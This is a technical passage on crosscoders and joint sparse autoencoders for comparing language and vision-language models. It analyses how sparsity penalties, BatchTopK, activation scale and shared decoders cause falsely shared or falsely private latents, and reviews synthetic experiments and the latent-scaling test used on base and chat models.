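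None of these penalties depends on what the latents mean. Suppose model A has a private concept for legal disclaimers, model B has one for medical disclaimers, and both are active on the same tokens. Merging them into one latent reduces the penalty as much as merging two copies of the same concept. Penalties that discourage false private latents therefore also encourage some falsely shared ones.

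### How small differences break the tie

Two models rarely use a concept in exactly the same way, and under the summed L1 penalty even a small difference can determine whether the concept is split. A shared latent has one activation per token and two fixed decoder lengths, so the ratio between its contributions to A and B never changes. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models on half of its tokens, and 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B on the other half. The best single latent leaves about 5% of the total squared strength unexplained. Two private latents explain all of it, with an L1 penalty of 2 on every token.

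Minder and colleagues describe a case where the models apply the same concept to different but overlapping sets of tokens. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents: a shared one for the overlap, one for the tokens where only the chat model applies the concept, and one for the tokens where only the base model does. But two private latents, each covering all of one model's uses, give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty with one fewer entry. So when entries are scarce, training with the summed L1 penalty favors this misleading solution.

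BatchTopK instead favors the three-latent solution on the overlap, because that solution activates one latent there and the two-latent solution activates two. However, the three-latent solution needs a third dictionary entry. Which solution training favors depends on how often the overlap occurs and whether dictionary entries or active slots are scarcer.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, force each of these to have the same decoder direction in both models, and reduce its sparsity penalty to between 0.1 and 0.2 times the normal rate. Their formula also counts the common direction only once. A concept of strength 1 then incurs a penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 in one of these latents, compared with 2 in an ordinary shared latent or a private pair. This strongly favors sharing, but only for concepts whose directions match closely and only until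 the reserved latents are used up.

### Why scarce entries favor sharing

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' argument about net benefit, introduced earlier, shows that L1 crosscoders have a preference between shared and private latents when entries are scarce, although the penalties alone would suggest that they have none.

The reduction in loss from giving a concept a latent can be calculated exactly when the concept has constant strength s in one model. If the latent reconstructs an amount t of the concept, the loss on each token where the concept appears is (s − t)² + λt. The best choice is t = s − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² compared with leaving the concept out. If s is below λ/2, the best choice is t = 0. With λ = 0.4 and s = 1, a private latent lowers the loss by 0.64, and a shared latent does this in both models, for a total of 1.28. Two private latents give the same total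 but use two dictionary entries instead of one.

A dictionary that is short of entries should therefore store concepts the models share as shared latents, which frees entries for other uses. It should also neglect concepts that only one model has. A shared concept that appears on 1% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.0128. A concept of the same strength in only one model has to appear on 2% of tokens to lower the loss as much. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that private latents compete by covering several concepts at once, which makes them active more often and harder to interpret. They tested this on synthetic data.

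Under this formula, the penalty can also erase one side of a shared latent. If the concept has strength 1 in A but only 0.15 in B, its strength in B is below λ/2 = 0.2, so the best length for the B side is zero. The latent then looks private to A, although B has the concept too.

So sharing a latent gives the lower loss when the entry it frees reduces the error by more than sharing adds. For example, if the earlier concept, whose strengths in the two models differ on half of its tokens, appears on 1% of all tokens, using one latent for it adds about 0.0012 to the average reconstruction error. Storing another common concept in the freed entry would offset this if that concept appeared on more than roughly 0.1% of tokens. If the best remaining concept is rarer, splitting gives the lower loss. Splitting should therefore affect frequent concepts more than rare ones, because the error from a poor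 fit grows with the concept's frequency while the value of a freed entry stays the same.

Under BatchTopK, the same comparison applies to places among the active latents. A second latent for the concept is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than the weakest latent that would otherwise be active. When the average number of active latents is high, that weakest latent contributes little, so displacing it to split the concept barely increases the error. When the average is low, sharing one latent gives a lower loss even if the dictionary has many unused entries.

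The encoder can add to this bias. Kassem and colleagues describe a crosscoder whose encoder averages the two models' readings before BatchTopK selects which latents stay active. A latent that responds to only one model therefore scores half as much as one that responds equally to both, unless training doubles its encoder weights.

### Two half-sized dictionaries

If splitting is complete, every latent has a decoder direction in only one model. Each model's reconstruction then uses a separate set of latents, and the loss of the joint dictionary is the sum of two independent losses. With m latents divided evenly, the crosscoder amounts to two sparse autoencoders of width m/2, except that each encoder can still use both models' activations. Under BatchTopK, the two halves also divide the fixed number of nonzero latent activations allowed per batch.

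If s of the m latents are shared and the two models divide the rest equally, each model has s + (m − s)/2 = (m + s)/2 latents available. A crosscoder with 16,384 latents gives each model 8,192 if it is fully split, but 15,565 if 90% of the latents are shared. Moderate splitting therefore does little harm to reconstruction, and a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a dictionary has not split. Splitting mostly harms the comparison between models, because anyone using a fully split dictionary has to match latents across two separate lists, which crosscoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

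### When one model has larger activations

The calculations so far are for two models with activations of similar size. Suppose instead that every concept in B is three times as strong as it is in A, and λ is still 0.4. A latent for a concept found only in A lowers the loss by 0.64, as before. One for a concept found only in B lowers it by (3 − 0.2)² = 7.84, and a latent shared by both models lowers it by 8.48.

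An entry for a concept that B has is now only 8% more valuable if A has the concept too, whereas before it was twice as valuable. An entry for a concept that A has is more than thirteen times as valuable if B has it too. A small dictionary will therefore fill up with B's concepts and include A's mainly when B shares them. BatchTopK has a similar bias, because it gives priority to latents with stronger activations and larger decoder norms, as *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) notes.

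Unequal activation scales also distort the labels. A perfectly shared latent whose decoder vectors have length 1 in A and 3 in B has a relative decoder norm of 0.25 on the sum formula and 0.17 on the maximum formula. If B's activations are ten times as large as A's, the scores are 0.09 and 0.05, and the latent counts as private to B under the usual cut-offs.

Differences in activation scale can matter even when the loss corrects for them. Ognev and colleagues divide each model's squared error by the squared size of its activations, so large activations do not dominate the reconstruction term. But they also choose the active latents by adding up the models' codes, and the typical size of a token's activations differed by three orders of magnitude across their four models. When they added the raw codes, Gemma 3 accounted for 93% of the selection and Qwen3 for 7%, which left almost nothing for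 Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Rescaling the activations beforehand left the shares uneven, with Gemma's falling to 7% and Llama's rising to 40%. Rescaling the codes instead gave each model about a quarter of the selection.

The problem barely showed in average reconstruction. Relative to separate autoencoders, it was 91.9% with raw codes and 93.0% with rescaled ones. That average alone would not have revealed that one model determined nearly all the latent selections.

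A constant offset in the activations can also waste capacity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on many models and found that the share of dead latents, which never activate, ranged from under 5% to over 95%. The worst cases had a few activation dimensions that were large on every input. Each latent's response depends mostly on this constant part, so latents that point away from it are dead from the start. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, subtracting the average activation reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

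Simon and colleagues studied single models, but a crosscoder adds both models' readings before deciding whether a latent is active. A large offset in one model could therefore disable latents that the other model needs. The risk is probably small for language models, since they were able to train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. It may be larger for vision and biology models.

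### Duplicates that pass cross-reconstruction

When each model has its own code, a dictionary can split while its decoders look perfectly shared. Suppose latents 12 and 57 both represent apologies, and a sentence contains an apology of strength 3:

| | Latent 12 | Latent 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in A's code | 3 | 0 |
| Activation in B's code | 0 | 3 |
| Decoder length in A | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder length in B | 1 | 1 |

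Both latents have the correct apology direction in both decoders. A's code and B's code therefore each reconstruct both models' activations perfectly, even though the two codes have no active latent in common.

A whole dictionary can work like this. If the models share n concepts and the dictionary has at least 2n latents, it can store every concept twice, with A's encoder using one set of copies and B's encoder the other. Cross-reconstruction doesn't prevent this split, and makes it harder to see, because it trains latent 12's direction in B and latent 57's direction in A. Every latent ends up with a relative decoder norm of 0.5, whereas in a split crosscoder, scores of 0 and 1 would reveal the split. Finding these duplicates requires comparing the two codes on the same inputs.

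Universal sparse autoencoders can fail this way because only one model supplies the code at each training step, so the loss never compares two codes. Duplication only wastes width. SPARC chooses one set of active latents for all models, so a duplicate also takes up an extra active slot, since the set must include both latents 12 and 57. Duplicates can still occur if there are slots to spare.

The single-model selection in SharedSAE is a more direct remedy, although Ognev and colleagues introduced it for another purpose. When A selects the latents, the set includes 12 but not 57. B's code is zero at latent 12, so B's reconstruction loses the apology. To avoid this error, B's encoder has to learn to use latent 12 as well.

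Their ablations fit this account. The score for reconstructing Gemma from latents it had selected by itself was 0.155 without single-model selection and 0.727 with single-model selection in half of the training steps. The cross-reconstruction score hardly changed, from 0.595 to 0.602, so it did not reveal how poorly Gemma selected latents by itself in the first case. These results do not prove that duplicates were the cause, since an encoder can select badly for other reasons.

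Cross-reconstruction encourages some agreement between models but does not guarantee it. When the team removed cross-reconstruction from the loss, the typical correlation between models' activations of the same latent fell from 0.87 to 0.70. But when they retrained the two earlier designs on language models, individual models often used most latents very unevenly.

### One decoder for two sources

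Some joint dictionaries have only one decoder direction per latent, which adds a geometric reason to split. These dictionaries are common in work on vision-language models such as CLIP, which map images and captions to vectors (embeddings) in the same space. Researchers often train one ordinary autoencoder on both kinds of embedding.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, analyze what such an autoencoder learns. They suppose that concept i has direction φᵢ in image embeddings and ψᵢ in caption embeddings, both of length 1. A matching image and caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths zᵢ:

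x = Σᵢ zᵢ φᵢ  and  y = Σᵢ zᵢ ψᵢ

Concepts are very rare and appear independently, so inputs with two or more concepts contribute almost nothing to the average loss. For the proofs, the encoder keeps only one active latent per input and uses the same weights as the decoder.

With n concepts, there are 2n directions to reconstruct. If the dictionary has at least 2n latents, giving each direction its own latent brings the main part of the loss to zero. A dictionary that uses one latent for both φᵢ and ψᵢ can match this only if the two directions are the same. Splitting therefore lowers this part of the loss for every concept whose image and caption directions differ at all.

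With fewer than 2n latents, some directions have to share a latent. Lee and colleagues prove that the best solution sorts the directions into groups and gives each group the single direction that fits it best. For two directions of equal weight with cosine ρ, this is the direction halfway between them, and the combined error is 1 − ρ. Merging the two directions closest in angle adds the least error, whatever they mean. Suppose the image and caption directions for cats have a cosine of 0.49, while the image directions for cats and dogs have a cosine of 0.7. Merging cats with dogs adds an error of 0.30, compared with 0.51 for merging the two cat directions, so a dictionary short of latents would have one latent for pictures of cats and dogs before it had one for cats in both pictures and captions.

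In practice, hedging can cause merging as well as geometry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges concepts that tend to occur together. Lee and colleagues exclude hedging by assuming that concepts are independent, but in real captions, "beach" and "sea" might share a latent even if their directions were at right angles. Hedging would not merge the two cat directions, however, because the autoencoder receives the picture and its caption as separate inputs.

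### What alignment costs

Some researchers add a second term to the loss, with weight λ, to make images and captions use the same latents. Lee and colleagues work out the effect of two such terms for a single concept. One is the group-sparse penalty of Kaushik and colleagues. The other is the Iso-Energy alignment loss, which is lower when latents are active in both codes.

If the concept always has strength 1, the group-sparse penalty has two thresholds:

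λ* = (1 − ρ) / (2 − √(1 + ρ))  and  λ** = √(1 + ρ)

Below λ*, the best dictionary keeps two separate latents and reconstructs both directions perfectly. Between λ* and λ**, it uses one latent halfway between the two directions. Above λ**, the penalty outweighs the benefit of representing the concept, and no latent is active. For the Iso-Energy loss, merging is better when λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and there is no upper threshold. If the directions are identical, ρ is 1 and any positive λ below the upper threshold merges them.

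How much merging raises the training loss depends on how far apart the directions are. Lee and colleagues estimated this distance for 65 kinds of object in MS-COCO, a collection of images with captions and object labels. They trained separate autoencoders on image and caption embeddings, then picked the image latent and the caption latent that best identified each kind of object. The average cosine distance between the two directions, 1 − ρ, was 0.511.

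A cosine distance of 0.511 means a cosine ρ of 0.489, or an angle of about 61°. The halfway direction is about 30° from each original and captures (1 + ρ)/2, or 74%, of each direction's squared length, so merging loses the other 26%. This loss is half the cosine distance, so halving the average distance gives the average loss over the 65 objects. At this angle, the group-sparse penalty merges the two latents when λ is between about 0.66 and 1.22, and the Iso-Energy loss merges them when λ is above 0.69.

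The 26% figure probably overstates the true loss, because training noise also moves the estimated directions apart. When the team trained two autoencoders on the same kind of embedding and compared latents that were often active together, the average distance was about 0.17, compared with 0.56 for image-caption pairs chosen in the same way. Among the pairs whose directions were most stable across training runs, the distance was about 0.27, which would put the loss nearer 14%. These stable pairs made up only 4% of the total and may not be typical. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the distance, since some remained even in these pairs.

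On real CLIP embeddings, the group-sparse penalty raised the reconstruction error of a shared autoencoder from 0.090 to 0.105. The Iso-Energy loss raised it only to 0.091 but did not improve the matching of images to captions, so it may have merged few latents at the weight used. Two separate autoencoders, each half as wide, had an error of 0.089. The shared autoencoder would be expected to have a similar error if it had already split into two halves, though the similarity does not prove that it had. Lee and colleagues recommend training the two autoencoders separately and matching their latents afterwards, which leaves the directions unchanged.

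A crosscoder avoids the geometric penalty differently, by giving each latent its own direction in each model. A shared latent can use φᵢ in one model and ψᵢ in the other, whatever the angle between them. The crosscoder also receives both models' activations for the same token at once, so one latent can represent the concatenated vector of φᵢ and ψᵢ exactly. Splitting therefore has to come from the sparsity rule, differences in how the models use the concept, or the course of training.

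This freedom ends if the designer forces the two directions to be equal, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do for their reserved latents. A concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning would again lose (1 − ρ)/2 of its squared length in each model. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, this share should usually be small, because most shared latents have well-aligned directions. It would be largest for the concepts that fine-tuning changed most, which are the ones an auditor wants to see.

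### The price of a better-aligned dictionary

Kaushik and colleagues prove that when image and caption embeddings are aligned, a split dictionary is never the only one that can reconstruct them exactly. They call a dictionary split if an image and a caption never share an active latent, even when they describe the same thing. Suppose there are n image-caption pairs, where every embedding has length 1 and the two embeddings in each pair have an inner product greater than some c > 0. Suppose also that a split dictionary with p latents reconstructs all the embeddings exactly, with at most K latents active at a time and no negative activations. Then a dictionary with p + n latents also reconstructs them exactly, with at most K + 1 active at a time, and the image and caption in every pair share an active latent.

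The proof constructs this dictionary one pair at a time. Since the image and caption embeddings have a positive inner product, at least one of the image's active latents, with direction u, must point partly the same way as one of the caption's, with direction v. The proof adds a latent for the part of v that is perpendicular to u, so the caption can replace v with a combination of u and the new latent. For example, if u and v have a cosine of 0.489, then v = 0.489u + 0.872w, where w is the new latent's direction. The caption's code now includes the image's latent, and the reconstruction is still exact.

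The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that alignment worsens reconstruction comes from a difference in the capacity allowed. Lee and colleagues replace two latents with one and accept the error. Kaushik and colleagues keep both old latents, add a third and allow one more to be active. Alignment requires a tradeoff in both cases, but a larger dictionary can use more latents instead of accepting more error.

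Kaushik and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images. Lee and colleagues could still download 2.82 million of these image-caption pairs. Literally adding one latent for each of those pairs would make the dictionary about 345 times as large, and it would then be closer to a copy of the data than to a list of concepts.

But the construction adds more latents than it needs to. The new direction w depends only on u and v, so pairs that use the same two latents can share w. Suppose half of the 8,192 latents serve images and half serve captions, each caption latent has one matching image latent, and every pair activates at least one such match. Then 4,096 new latents would be enough, and the dictionary would grow by half. The theorem does not assume such matches, and real dictionaries may not have them.

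The guarantee is also weak, because it ensures only that the two codes have a positive inner product, and a single shared latent is enough for that. With 32 equally active latents in each original code, the proof guarantees an inner product of only c/1,024. The other 31 caption latents can stay as separate from the image latents as before.

Ordinary training does little to favor even this solution, because the solution uses more latents to reach the same reconstruction. An encoder that always keeps exactly K latents also has no room for the extra one. Kaushik and colleagues therefore train with the group-sparse penalty instead of building the dictionary from their proof. At each step, they also block the same random 20% of latents in both codes, so the image and the caption can only use latents from the same remaining set. They set the penalty weight to 0.05, the largest they tried that did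 not push the average number of active latents below 32. Lee and colleagues' upper threshold suggests why the weight is limited. With a stronger penalty, leaving a concept out can give a lower loss than representing it in both codes.

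## Experiments on synthetic data with known shared concepts

Synthetic data let researchers check whether a private latent matches a private concept, which they can't do with activations from real models because nobody has a list of those models' concepts. Researchers make up the concepts, assign each to one or both of two imaginary models, and generate activations by adding up the directions of the concepts present. They can then train a joint dictionary on these activations and compare its latents with the concepts they made up.

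### Why private latents are active so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model of this kind to explain why, in their comparisons of Claude models, private latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and why many private latents responded to seemingly unrelated text. They could set the number of shared and private concepts, how often each appeared and how strong it was. A crosscoder trained on this data produced the same three groups of relative decoder norms as in real models. When the team rotated the shared concepts further between the two models, the latents' two decoder directions also moved further apart. This supports their view that a shared latent with misaligned directions represents a concept that both models have but use differently.

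Two runs gave different results:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Private concepts in each model | 75 | 100 |
| All concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents needed to split every shared concept | 750 | 1,200 |
| How often private latents were active | About as often as shared ones | More often than shared ones |

The second result fits the team's suggestion that private latents compete for scarce places by covering several concepts. However, the second dictionary still had more latents than concepts, so this competition must begin before latents run out. The runs don't show where it begins, because they differ in both the number of concepts and dictionary size.

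In comparisons of real models, a private latent that is active on a large share of tokens is therefore suspect. It may mix several private concepts, which would make it hard to interpret even if each concept were a real difference between the models.

### Common concepts that look private in both models

The toy model did not reproduce a second pattern from the Claude comparisons, where the two models had nearly the same number of private latents and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts in both models. In the toy model, the balance between the two private groups followed the planted proportions.

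Split concepts would produce this symmetry, because each adds one latent to each model's count. Suppose model A has 100 private concepts and model B has 50. If training also splits 1,000 common concepts, the counts become 1,100 and 1,050, which hides the real two-to-one ratio. The basic toy model probably split few common concepts, since its counts kept the planted ratio.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then changed the generator so that all concepts come from a common pool and each has a co-activation probability. A concept with probability 1 always appears in both models together, and a concept with probability 0 appears in each model independently. The crosscoder represented concepts with low co-activation probabilities as private latents, in equal numbers for the two models. Both models had all of these concepts, so the result directly demonstrates false private latents.

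A short calculation shows why. Let c be the share of a concept's tokens on which both models have it, with strength 1. On the remaining tokens only one model has it, and each model is equally often the one that does. The best single latent then leaves this fraction of the squared strength unexplained:

(1 − c) / (2(1 + c))

| Share of tokens in common (c) | Unexplained by one shared latent |
|---|---|
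| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0 | 50% |

Two private latents fully account for the concept with the same summed L1 penalty as one shared latent, but they use one more dictionary entry. Splitting the concept therefore becomes more favorable as the models' uses of it diverge.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a concept for refusing requests, which in the fine-tuned model might also depend on the user's prompt. The label "private" would be wrong for such a concept, and "shared" would hide the change.

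The team calls the second version a crude mock-up and considers it only a plausible explanation for part of the symmetry. The symmetry could also have come from using too many chat transcripts, which activate chatbot concepts in both models. But when the team trained without transcripts, the number of private latents fell by about 20% and the two sides stayed about equal. The symmetry did not appear in the open Gemma replication, so the team suspects that it comes from their own models or training setup.

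### Designated shared latents

If competition with shared concepts makes private latents dense, giving the shared concepts cheap latents of their own should help. This is the purpose of the designated shared latents described earlier. The loss becomes

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λₛ Σₛ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λᵣ Σᵣ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where Σₛ runs over the designated latents, each with one direction dᵢ for both models, and Σᵣ runs over the rest. With λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λᵣ, designated latents can be active on many tokens and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves less of it for the ordinary latents to compete over.

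On real models, private latents became less dense and, in the team's informal judgment, easier to interpret. In one comparison, about 90% of them related to the behaviour planted during training. The drop in density is limited evidence, because the team chose the number of designated latents and the penalty ratio to make private latents about as dense as shared ones had been. The private latents also remained symmetric. If split concepts cause the symmetry, the remedy did not remove those concepts. This would be expected, because a latent with one activation for both models cannot represent a concept that the models apply to different tokens, however low its penalty is.

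### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach in their dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves latents for private concepts. Before training, they divide the dictionary into a block for model A, a block for model B and a shared block. Each model's activations can only enter and leave through its own block and the shared one. The loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors, plus a small term that revives dead latents. BatchTopK keeps the codes sparse.

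A latent in model A's block has a decoder norm of exactly zero in model B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect the latent. The designer sets the relative decoder norm to 1 or 0 in advance, so it is no longer evidence about the models. A latent in A's block can still learn a concept that B also has.

The synthetic test has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, so the data contain superposition. Each model has 51 private concepts, or 2.5% of the total, and the other 1,946 are shared. Concepts differ in how often they appear, and some tend to appear together. When a concept is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The generator applies a random linear transformation and a shift to the concept directions in model B to imitate a different architecture. The team trained dictionaries of several sizes on 800 million pairs of activations,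 using five random seeds.

The team counts a latent as matching a concept if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions almost never come that close. For designs without reserved blocks, the team calls a latent private if its relative decoder norm, computed with the sum formula, is above 0.8 or below 0.2. This rule is looser than the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, since it allows the latent's shorter decoder direction to be up to a quarter as long as the longer one.

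The dedicated crosscoder found more of the private concepts than an ordinary one but usually produced more false positives. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which the team considers the most realistic case. Some of the false positives matched a shared concept, and others matched no concept.

In the same test, with 2,048 latents, one for every concept, both designs also learned private concepts later than shared ones, though the delay was shorter with reserved blocks. Rarity can't explain the delay, because the generator assigns concept frequencies at random. So if training stops early, the dictionary will miss more of the differences between the models than of what they share.

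### How reserved latents fill up

A simplified calculation of the best dictionary's contents shows why the gain and the errors occur together. It assumes that the dictionary has 1,024 latents, half the number of concepts, and that a latent's value depends only on how often its concept appears and how many models it helps to reconstruct. The generator's frequency decay makes the most common concept about eight times as frequent as the rarest.

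In an ordinary crosscoder, only 18 of the 102 private concepts are frequent enough to compete with the shared ones, which count double because they occur in both models. If 5% of the dictionary, or 51 latents, is reserved for each model, the remaining 922 latents form a shared block that covers the most common 47% of the shared concepts. More than a thousand shared concepts are left over, and using a latent in A's block for one of them reduces the loss as much as using it for an equally frequent private concept.

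| | Ordinary crosscoder | 5% reserved for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Private concepts found, out of 102 | 18 | About 50 |
| Shared concepts stored as two private latents | 0 | About 26 |

About half of A's block ends up holding real differences. The other half holds the most common leftover shared concepts, which also appear in B's block. Reserving the blocks therefore creates split pairs, even though the blocks have exactly as many places as there are private concepts. Real training is more complicated, and these numbers don't predict the measured rates. But the calculation suggests that reserving capacity while shared concepts still lack a latent directly causes false private latents.

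A dictionary with more latents than concepts can instead reserve too many latents for each model. If it has 4,096 latents and reserves 5% for each model, each block has about 205 latents for 51 private concepts. The other 154 or so can only duplicate other latents, learn fragments or mixtures of concepts, or stay unused.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest filtering out the latents that match no concept by testing whether they can be interpreted. Latents that match a shared concept would pass this test because they have a clear meaning, so someone has to check whether the other model has the concept too. Whether finding more differences is worth more false alarms therefore depends on how many latents an auditor can check. Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen reserves more than 6,500 latents for each model.

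The measured error rates also depend on how many private concepts the designer plants. The false-positive rate is the share of latents labelled private that are labelled wrongly. Suppose 5% of the 1,946 shared concepts each produced one false private latent. There would then be 97 false latents and at most 102 private concepts to find. If there were only 10 private concepts, the same 97 false latents would make up at least nine out of ten private findings. This matters for narrow fine-tuning, which may change very little.

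Penalizing the use of the private block is an alternative to making it smaller. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reserves 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary for each model, with and without an extra penalty on the private latents. The penalty should push concepts common to the models back into the shared block, but it also reduces the benefit of representing weak private concepts.

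### An unequal comparison

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested designated shared latents on the same data. They designated 10% of the dictionary as shared. Because BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, they instead allowed these latents to be active about twice as often. This version, too, found fewer private concepts than the dedicated crosscoder and learned them later.

But the test data put designated latents at a disadvantage. The random transformation leaves a concept's direction in B almost at right angles to its direction in A, while a designated latent must use the same direction in both. At best it can point halfway between the two, at a cosine of about 0.71 to each, which is below the 0.8 needed to count as finding the concept in both. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed these latents for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, where most directions match.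 The result is a good reason not to use them across architectures, but it gives little evidence about which remedy is better for auditing fine-tuning.

### Forced sharing, close directions and curved concepts

Ognev and colleagues used planted concepts to test whether forcing models to share latents does harm. They generated activations for three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions from 512 concepts. Their shared dictionary recovered as many concepts as separate autoencoders whose latents could be matched freely afterwards. Training on all three models together also improved recovery, most for the narrowest model. This is good evidence that forced sharing is harmless when the models have the same concepts. But the team does not describe any private concepts in this data, so the test does not show whether forced sharing would hide them.

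Lee and colleagues varied how far apart a concept's image and caption directions were. When the directions were identical, one shared autoencoder did better than two separate ones of half the width. When they were close but not identical, the shared autoencoder often merged them into one direction and reconstructed the data less well. At a cosine distance of 0.5, a stronger Iso-Energy loss aligned the latents better but recovered the true directions less accurately. A strong enough group-sparse penalty made both alignment and recovery worse. Training two autoencoders and matching their latents afterwards did better on both measures, although during training these autoencoders can't exploit what images and captions have in common.

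All these tests assume that a concept is a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, study dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions, called blocks, with a separate activation for each direction. They trained a crosscoder with such blocks on data with 64 shared concepts and 32 private to each model. It often put a private concept of model A and a private concept of model B into the same block.

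A block with three directions can use one for a straight-line concept in model A and two for a different, circular concept in model B. An ordinary latent could not represent both well, because its single activation would force them to appear on the same tokens with the same strength. The block would look shared when judged by decoder lengths, because it has decoder directions in both models. Reserving blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer, although the same remedy creates false private latents in another setting.

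Jerpelea and Ananthram also found splitting in dictionaries trained on a single model. Some curved concepts took up two blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. The concepts that split varied with the random seed, and each concept occupied a single block in at least one of ten runs. When the team allowed eight active blocks for samples that contained only four concepts, every concept split. Some of the splitting in a crosscoder may therefore be unrelated to differences between the models.

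### What the generators leave out

The person who writes a generator chooses the number of concepts, and the two runs of the toy model show that the results depend heavily on that choice. Nobody knows the ratio of latents to concepts for a real model. The dense private latents in real comparisons fit Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' view that real dictionaries are too small, but they could have other causes.

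In Jiralerspong and Bricken's data, a shared concept appears on the same tokens and with the same strength in both models. Their data therefore lack the differences in use that produced symmetric private latents in the co-activation experiment. Their error rates measure competition for latents and may be too low for models that use shared concepts differently.

In synthetic data, a planted private concept is absent from the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that a private latent in a comparison of real models means only that one model has a particular representation. The other model may represent the same concept differently, so there is no equally clear way to judge whether a real private latent is correct.

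Finally, the generator draws its directions evenly from the whole space, whereas a few directions can dominate real activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the effect of this by training crosscoders on two identical copies of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, so every concept is shared. Only 2.7% of the 50 top-ranked latents recurred when training started from a different random seed. This rose to 91.3% when the crosscoder no longer had to represent the strongest direction of variation in each copy, but only to 3.3% when a random direction was left out instead. These figures measure agreement between training runs, not how many latents the copies share, but a latent that disappears in another run is poor evidence for either a shared or a private concept.

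## Measurements on base models and their fine-tuned versions

Real language models have no planted concepts to check a private latent against, but researchers can look for the latent's direction in the other model's activations. If a latent is labeled "chat-only" but its direction also appears in the base model on the same tokens, the label is wrong. Minder and colleagues applied this check to Gemma 2 2B, and most of the chat-only latents from a standard L1 crosscoder failed it.

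### Two ways to get a false chat-only label

In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty shrinks a concept's direction in the base decoder to zero although the base model has the concept. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.4, and a refusal concept has strength 0.4 in the chat model and 0.18 in the base model. The penalty removes the concept's direction from the decoder of any model where its strength is below λ/2, here 0.2, so the base direction shrinks to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, although the concept is almost half as strong in the base model as in the chat model. No other latent represents the concept in the base model, so it becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

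In latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept for the base model. The pair of apology latents described earlier is the simplest case, but the match need not be one to one. For example, a chat-only latent might represent medical disclaimers, while the base reconstruction of the same text combines a latent for medicine with one for warnings. The base reconstruction is then accurate, so the decoupling can't be detected from its error.

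Both artifacts give a relative decoder norm close to 1, as does a concept that fine-tuning really introduced, so the norm alone cannot separate the three cases. There is also no natural cut-off, because decoder vectors in a standard crosscoder practically never have a length of exactly zero, as Jiralerspong and Bricken note.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, finds how large a copy of a latent best fits a given set of vectors. Let fᵢ be the latent's activation on token i, d its direction in the chat decoder, and yᵢ the target vector for that token. The test chooses the factor β that minimizes

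Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Expanding the square gives

β² ‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero then gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

If d has length 1 and the latent is always either 0 or 1, β is the average amount of d in the target over the tokens where the latent is active. For example, if the concept has strength 0.5 in the base model on 80 of 100 such tokens and 0 on the other 20, β is 0.4. β would also be 0.4 if the concept had strength 0.4 on all 100, so β combines how strong a concept is with how often it is present.

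The team computes β for both models and divides the base value by the chat value. The division corrects for the L1 penalty's effect on the chat direction. In the refusal example, the penalty also shrinks the chat direction, from 0.4 to 0.2. The best factor is then 2 for the chat model and 0.9 for the base model. Dividing 0.9 by 2 gives 0.45, the true ratio of the strengths.

Two choices of target give two different ratios:

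- **Error ratio.** The target is what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The chat remainder includes the latent's own contribution. The base remainder includes the concept only if the dictionary failed to represent it there, so a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage.
- **Reconstruction ratio.** The target is each model's full reconstruction. A chat-only latent adds almost nothing to the base reconstruction, so a high ratio means that other latents put the same content there, as in decoupling.

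| Situation | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | Near 0 | Low |
| Complete shrinkage | High | Low |
| Latent decoupling | Near 0 | High |
| Ordinary shared latent | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The reconstruction ratio is rarely zero even for a concept that only the chat model has, because the concept's direction partly overlaps with those of other latents. The team therefore calls a latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

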